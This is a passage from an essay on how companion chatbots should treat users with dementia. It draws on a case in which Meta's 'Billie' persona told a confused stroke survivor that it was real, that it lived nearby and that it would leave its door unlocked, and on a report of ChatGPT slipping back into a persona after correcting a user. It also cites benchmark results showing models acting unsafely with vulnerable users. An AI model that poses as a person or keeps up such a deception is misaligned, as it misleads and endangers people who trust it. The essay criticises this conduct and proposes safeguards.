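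The chatbot should refuse to help with any plan to visit the persona or send it money, and should correct the belief behind the plan. The refusal should cover only plans that involve the persona. If a man with dementia asks for train times to visit his sister, the chatbot should provide them and perhaps suggest that he tell her when he will arrive.

A correction from a persona such as Billie may also convince a user who would reject it from his wife or other relatives, since victims of romance fraud tend to take their doubts to the fraudster and believe the answer. The correction has to last, though. ChatGPT corrected Micky Small but then slipped back into its persona.

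### How models respond to users at risk

*GrandGuard*, which cites Wongbandue's death as one reason for the research, also comes closest to testing these responses. Fan and colleagues sent ten models 500 messages that are riskier from an older person than from a younger one. In one example, someone asks for the highest tower nearby and adds that they are old and life feels meaningless. A reply counted as safe only if it acknowledged the risk and avoided helping the user come to harm.

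Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied safely 89.8% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 56.2%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 45.0% and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini 22.6%. The scoring is strict, since a reply that steered the user towards a safer course without mentioning the risk would fail. GPT-5.1 failed to do either in only 13.6% of cases. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Several models identified risks that they did not act on. When Fan and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the messages, it marked 95.2% as unsafe, yet fewer than half of its replies were safe. They call this a knowledge–action gap. It may help explain how a chatbot can answer "I had a stroke" with a heart emoji.

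They narrowed the gap without retraining the models. A separate program checked each message for risk, wrote guidance about it, and placed that guidance in front of the message before the main model replied. The share of safe replies rose to 91.7% for GPT-5.1 and 88.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A companion company could use the same method to tell its model that a user has mentioned confusion and seems to be planning a visit. But the study tested single messages to models with no persona, and a model that has played a flirtatious character for a week may be harder to redirect.

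No published test appears to examine how a companion persona answers a user who says he is confused and then asks whether it is real, but researchers already have most of what they need to build one. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) uses a language model to play 30 vulnerable users, with and without delusions, and varies how quickly their distress grows. Comparing the two versions of a user shows how the delusion changes the chatbot's replies. *DemMA* (2026) simulates people with different types of dementia, including their memory loss, over long conversations. A test could combine the two approaches, have the simulated user propose a trip, and record whether the chatbot corrects him and whether it later slips back into character.

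Results from simulations would still need to be confirmed with real people. *An Interactive LLM-Based Simulator for Dementia-Related Activities of Daily Living* (2026), which describes a tool for practising dementia care, warns that unrealistic simulations can produce systems that do well in the simulator but fail in real care.

### Truth and untruth in dementia care

People who care for someone with dementia have argued for decades about how honest to be, usually over cases such as an 85-year-old woman asking when her mother, who died 40 years ago, is coming to collect her.

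When a woman with dementia asks where her dead mother is, a carer using reality orientation, an approach that reminds people of the date, the place and the facts of their lives, would gently tell her that her mother is dead. She may then grieve as if for the first time, and again the next day when she has forgotten. Validation, which the social worker Naomi Feil developed partly in reaction to reality orientation, responds to the feeling behind the question. The carer might say "You miss her. What was she like?", which is neither a correction nor a lie. A carer using a therapeutic lie, a deliberate untruth meant to spare her distress, would say that her mother is coming later.

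Lying to people with dementia is common among carers. *Fake bus stops for persons with dementia?* cites studies in which more than 90% of carers said they occasionally lied to the person they looked after. *An ethnographic study to develop a taxonomy of lies* reports that professional carers admit to lying even where their codes of practice forbid it.

*To Lie or Not to Lie* (Casey, Lynch and colleagues, 2020) reports on focus groups in Ireland with 14 people with memory problems and 18 carers. Everyone rejected lying with the intention to deceive, though they accepted a "white lie" in some circumstances. *Should I Lie*, from the Institute of Public Health in Ireland, adds that people preferred distraction or avoidance to a lie. Carers in that report worried that lying could damage trust and that going along with a mistake could deepen the confusion. These were small groups of people who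 could still discuss the question, and someone with more advanced dementia might feel differently.

Guidance tends to permit untruths only as a last resort, although its emphasis varies. Alzheimers NZ's *When someone asks for mum* suggests that it is sometimes kindest to step into the person's reality for a while. The bioethicist Rebecca Dresser ranks the options from distraction and redirection to outright lies, which she would allow only to protect the person from physical or psychological harm.

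The MDS, an advisory body to Germany's health insurers, gives the most exact conditions for using "fictional worlds", such as the fake bus stops in some nursing homes where a resident who wants to leave can wait for a bus that never comes. According to *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (Kolb, 2026), the MDS considers a fictional world justifiable only if it relieves distress or improves wellbeing for a particular person in a particular situation, if no other suitable option exists, and if its main purpose is not to save staff trouble. Staff must keep reviewing it, and the MDS rejects standardised versions.

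### Companion robots

Philosophers have had a similar argument about robots. Robert Sparrow argued in 2002 that a robot pet can make its owner significantly happier only if she deludes herself about what it is, and that it is wrong to design a product that relies on that delusion. Amanda and Noel Sharkey also regard the illusion that a robot has a mind as deceptive, even if nobody intends to deceive, because they are concerned with the false belief itself.

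Tom Sorell and Heather Draper define deception much more narrowly. In their view, a robot deceives someone only if its design explicitly misleads her and she believes that it is a real person or animal. An old woman who strokes a robot seal and talks to it may simply be enjoying it, as people enjoy dolls and films. Mark Coeckelbergh adds that the user, the robot and the setting create the illusion together, so the robot's design alone does not determine whether it deceives.

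Wang, Perugia and colleagues (2025), in *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia*, tried to check these claims against 26 studies involving 558 people with dementia. They could not establish which features of a robot lead people to false beliefs, partly because only seven studies described how staff introduced the robot. Staff in four of these said it was a robot, and a caregiver in another introduced it much like a human baby. Of the 13 studies that reported what staff said during the sessions, eight included truthful or neutral explanations and five included remarks that kept up the illusion, such as that the robot loved the person. No study reported telling participants the truth afterwards.

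Many of the studies report benefits, but most were small. In one, 11 people spent half an hour with PARO, a robotic baby seal, five days a week for six weeks, and the researchers reported better mood and sleep and less pain. In 2017, Wendy Moyle and colleagues published a much larger trial with 415 residents of Australian nursing homes. Some received PARO, some received the same seal with its robotic functions switched off, and the rest had their usual care. Residents looked at and talked to the working robot more than the inactive one, but the three groups did not differ on a standard agitation questionnaire. A soft toy that does not appear to respond may therefore supply some of the comfort.

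ElliQ, a talking device shaped like a table lamp, resembles a companion chatbot. New York State's Office for the Aging reported in 2023 that its ElliQ programme had produced a "95% reduction in loneliness", but without a comparison group nobody can say how much of this was due to the device. Even if the figure is inflated, the programme shows that some older people will accept company from a device that does not pose as a person.

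All of these philosophers could condemn what Billie said without changing their positions. It meets even Sorell and Draper's narrow definition of deception, since the persona had a woman's face and told a man it was real, and he believed it. Unlike Billie, PARO cannot answer a question about what it is or ask anyone to visit.

### Whether a carer's lie can excuse a company's

A nurse who tells a woman that her dead mother is on the way is usually responding to distress that already exists. A company might argue that if nurses may do this, a chatbot may tell a lonely man that it is real, since both falsehoods may comfort. But Billie created the false belief that its later answers protected. Nobody had told Wongbandue the truth about Billie, so he was not distressed by it.

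A carer also has information that a chatbot lacks. In an example that Wang and colleagues take from Dresser's work, a man's wife became upset whenever he said goodbye, so he began telling her he was going shopping. He had seen how she reacted to the truth, could see whether the lie worked, and would be back to deal with the consequences. A chatbot receives only typed messages, so it cannot tell, for example, that the user has put on his coat.

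A nurse who lies to a patient can be asked to justify the lie to a manager, a regulator or the patient's daughter. Billie's message had no author who could be questioned this way, and apparently nobody at Meta read it before Wongbandue did. The persona would fail all the MDS conditions, because Meta offered the same character to everyone, reviewed no individual's case, had an honest alternative available, and gained from the time people spent chatting.

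Carers do not always lie for good reasons either. *An ethnographic study to develop a taxonomy of lies* describes earlier research that concluded families used deception mainly for informal social control, to get their relative to do what they wanted. This weakens the contrast between the carers' purposes and the company's, but it hardly helps the company's case, since it is a reason to be stricter with carers.

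A harder case is when a carer wants the chatbot to lie. Suppose a daughter sets up a companion that speaks as her late father, because her mother asks for him every evening, and she sits with her mother while they talk. In purpose, knowledge and accountability, this is much closer to ordinary care. Even so, the chatbot could ask her mother about him and play the songs he liked without claiming to be him. If it says it is her husband, she may reasonably ask when he is coming home. The chatbot will then have to lie again, and if the daughter is away that night, her mother might leave the house to meet him.

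Companies should also not count on the model to question such a request. Kolb asked four models about fake bus stops in five ways, ranging from a neutral question to a request for help from an experienced ward manager whose team already supported the idea. One of the four, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then scored every answer, including its own, from 0 to 7 for ethical care, such as whether it mentioned the deception. From the neutral question to the manager's request, GPT-5's average fell from 7.0 to 4.0 and Mistral Large's from 6.0 to 0.2. The manager asked for practical help rather than an assessment, which explains some of the drop, and each average covers only five answers. Still, a model that raises fewer concerns when a ward manager sounds confident would probably do the same when the request comes from a user's confident daughter.

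Companion companies can learn more from the honest techniques used in dementia care. If a user is hurt to learn that his companion is software, the chatbot can say once, briefly, what it is, and then respond to the hurt: "You hoped somebody was there. It makes sense to feel sad about that." It can then ask about the people he misses. The truth may still upset him, perhaps as much as a bereavement, and the case for honesty is weaker than usual if he will forget it by morning. Honesty is still the better choice because he can act on a false answer when nobody is watching.

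### Involving someone the user trusts

A chatbot can encourage a user to tell somebody about his plans without contacting anyone itself. This has little downside, but the wording matters. "Show this conversation to someone you trust" is safer than "Tell your son" because it lets him choose whom to tell, and his son might be the person stealing from him. The suggestion also works only if he is willing to follow it, and Wongbandue refused all day to say whom he was visiting.

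The next step is to alert a contact the user chose earlier, as US brokerage firms already can. FINRA, which oversees these firms, has for years required them to make a reasonable effort to get the name of a trusted contact for each individual customer. The firm may speak to this person if it suspects exploitation or declining capacity, but the contact gets no power over the account.

A second rule lets a firm pause a payment or transaction if it reasonably believes that someone is exploiting the customer. The rule covers customers aged 65 or over, and younger adults who the firm reasonably believes cannot protect their own interests because of an impairment. A hold can last up to 55 business days, but the firm may extend it beyond 25 only if it has reported the matter to a state authority or a court.

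FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which only 42% of investors said they had named a trusted contact, up from 38% in 2021. Of those who had not, 81% did not recall anyone asking them to, and 49% said they would be willing. If a companion app hid this option in its settings, far fewer people would probably name a contact, so the app should ask every new user directly.

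The rules seem to reduce abuse. In *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse*, Carlin, Umar and Yi (2022) compared states before and after they adopted similar laws, which let financial professionals delay payments and call a trusted contact but don't require them to. Reported abuse fell by 15%, according to Rice Business' *The Front Line Against Elder Financial Abuse*. Financial crimes against older people also fell in FBI data, which suggests that the professionals, who made those reports, had not simply begun to handle cases without reporting them. Isolated people benefited most, and complaints against advisers did not rise. The law firm Moore & Van Allen cites FINRA as saying that holds have prevented losses of $10,000 to $200,000.

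OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a version of the trusted contact for chatbots. An adult user can nominate another adult, who must accept. If software detects that the user may be discussing self-harm in a seriously worrying way, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. Trained staff then review the case, with a target of one hour, and can send the contact a short message that gives the general reason but no transcript. The feature covers only self-harm, so it would not be triggered by a confused user packing a suitcase to leave home.

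A version of the feature that also covered planned meetings with a persona could have alerted Wongbandue's family that his friend was a chatbot, which they did not know. The alert could have read, "He may be planning to travel to meet an AI character. There is no person to meet." It would have disclosed nothing to Linda about his health and very little about what he had written. She could also have shown him the alert, though he might not have believed it.

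The contact may be the abuser. Rice Business notes that people who financially exploit older adults are often carers, friends or close relatives, and describes an Alabama man who used a power of attorney to take $500,000 from a family member. FINRA therefore lets a firm skip the notification if it reasonably believes that the contact is involved in the exploitation. A companion company will seldom have grounds to believe this, but it can limit what an abuser gains. It should let the user change or remove the contact at any time, tell the user before it sends an alert, and never include the conversation. Even an alert without the conversation can do harm, for instance by revealing to a man's family that he has been flirting with a male persona, which is a reason to send one only for a concrete plan and after human review.

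### Limiting the account

Suspending an account because its owner seems confused would be the hardest response to defend. It punishes the owner for an undiagnosed disability and can cut him off from real people. Had Meta locked Wongbandue out of Messenger to protect him from its chatbot, he would also have lost contact there with his friends in Thailand.

Brokerage rules offer a model for a narrower measure. A firm that restricts an account after a suspicious transaction must still let legitimate payments through, such as regular bills. A companion company could similarly pause only the persona. If a user keeps planning to visit Billie after several clear corrections, the company can replace her for a few days with a plain assistant that has no face or romantic history. The company should tell him why, set an end date, and give him a person to complain to. There is no evidence yet on whether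 such a pause would help or simply distress him.

A companion company controls the source of the false belief and can stop it immediately. A bank or broker cannot stop a fraudster from contacting the customer, and the calls may continue even while a broker holds the money.

### Protection for everyone or only for some

Brokerage regulation is also moving towards protecting customers regardless of age or capacity. In August, FINRA (2026) asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to let firms delay a payment for up to ten business days if they reasonably suspect fraud against a customer of any age. This "speed bump", as FINRA calls it, is meant to give the firm time to talk to the customer away from the fraudster. The longer holds, which FINRA wants to extend to up to 145 business days, would remain limited to older and impaired customers. FINRA concedes that some customers will see delays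 as an imposition on their autonomy, and says it cannot estimate how large that burden would be.

The same division makes sense for companions. Unimpaired users lose very little when a companion tells the truth about being an AI and refuses money and invitations to meet, so a company should apply these rules to everyone. Doing so also protects people like Small and impaired people whose messages give no sign of a problem.

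*GrandGuard* shows how protection that is easily triggered can turn into prejudice. Fan and colleagues say that age should be only one cue among several and warn against patronising people. Yet under their rule for messages, a request is unsafe if the writer is identifiably old and mentions a listed risk without precautions. In comparing age groups, they also treat sexual topics as "consensual discussion" for younger adults but as a risk of coercion for older ones. A companion that followed this guidance literally would refuse to flirt with a healthy 75-year-old widow.

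Signs of impairment should still change how the chatbot tells the truth. A user who has mentioned confusion should get shorter sentences, more repetition and an earlier suggestion to involve someone else. The objection to universal rules is that they make every companion a little duller for the sake of a minority. That would be a fair objection to ending romance for everyone, but it is much weaker against a rule that only stops a persona from inviting people to a nonexistent apartment.

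### Two replies to Wongbandue

When Wongbandue told the chatbot that he'd had a stroke and was confused, but that he liked her, it kept flirting. A better reply would be: "Thank you for telling me about your stroke. That sounds hard. I'm a computer program called Billie. I'm not a person, so we can't meet. I'm happy to keep chatting. Who do you talk to when you feel confused?"

The reply puts one idea in each sentence and does not test him or suggest that he has dementia. It stops the flirtation without scolding him. It mentions meeting before anyone has proposed a trip because he had already said that Billie should visit him. A stroke survivor who knew all along that Billie was software would lose very little by reading this reply.

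Before the user asked whether the chatbot was real, it had told him that it lived 20 minutes away and would leave the door unlocked. A truthful answer has to correct those statements too: "No. I'm not a real person. I'm a computer program. I have no apartment, and nobody will be waiting for you in New York. I was wrong to say we could meet. Please don't travel to see me. Please show this message to someone you trust."

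The reply begins with "No" because he may not read to the end. It says more than "I'm an AI" because a 76-year-old man may not realize this means there is no apartment. It leaves out hearts and endearments because they could suggest that Billie was only being coy. If he asks again, Billie should give the same answer in nearly the same words, and if he asks for the address, Billie should say there isn't one.

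He might have forgotten all this by the morning he packed, or decided that someone was keeping Billie from him. The company should therefore keep the message fixed at the top of the conversation, where he would see it whenever he went back to check the address. Linda had hidden his phone by that morning, and if she had opened Messenger to look for the mysterious friend, she would have seen the message first and learned who the friend was.
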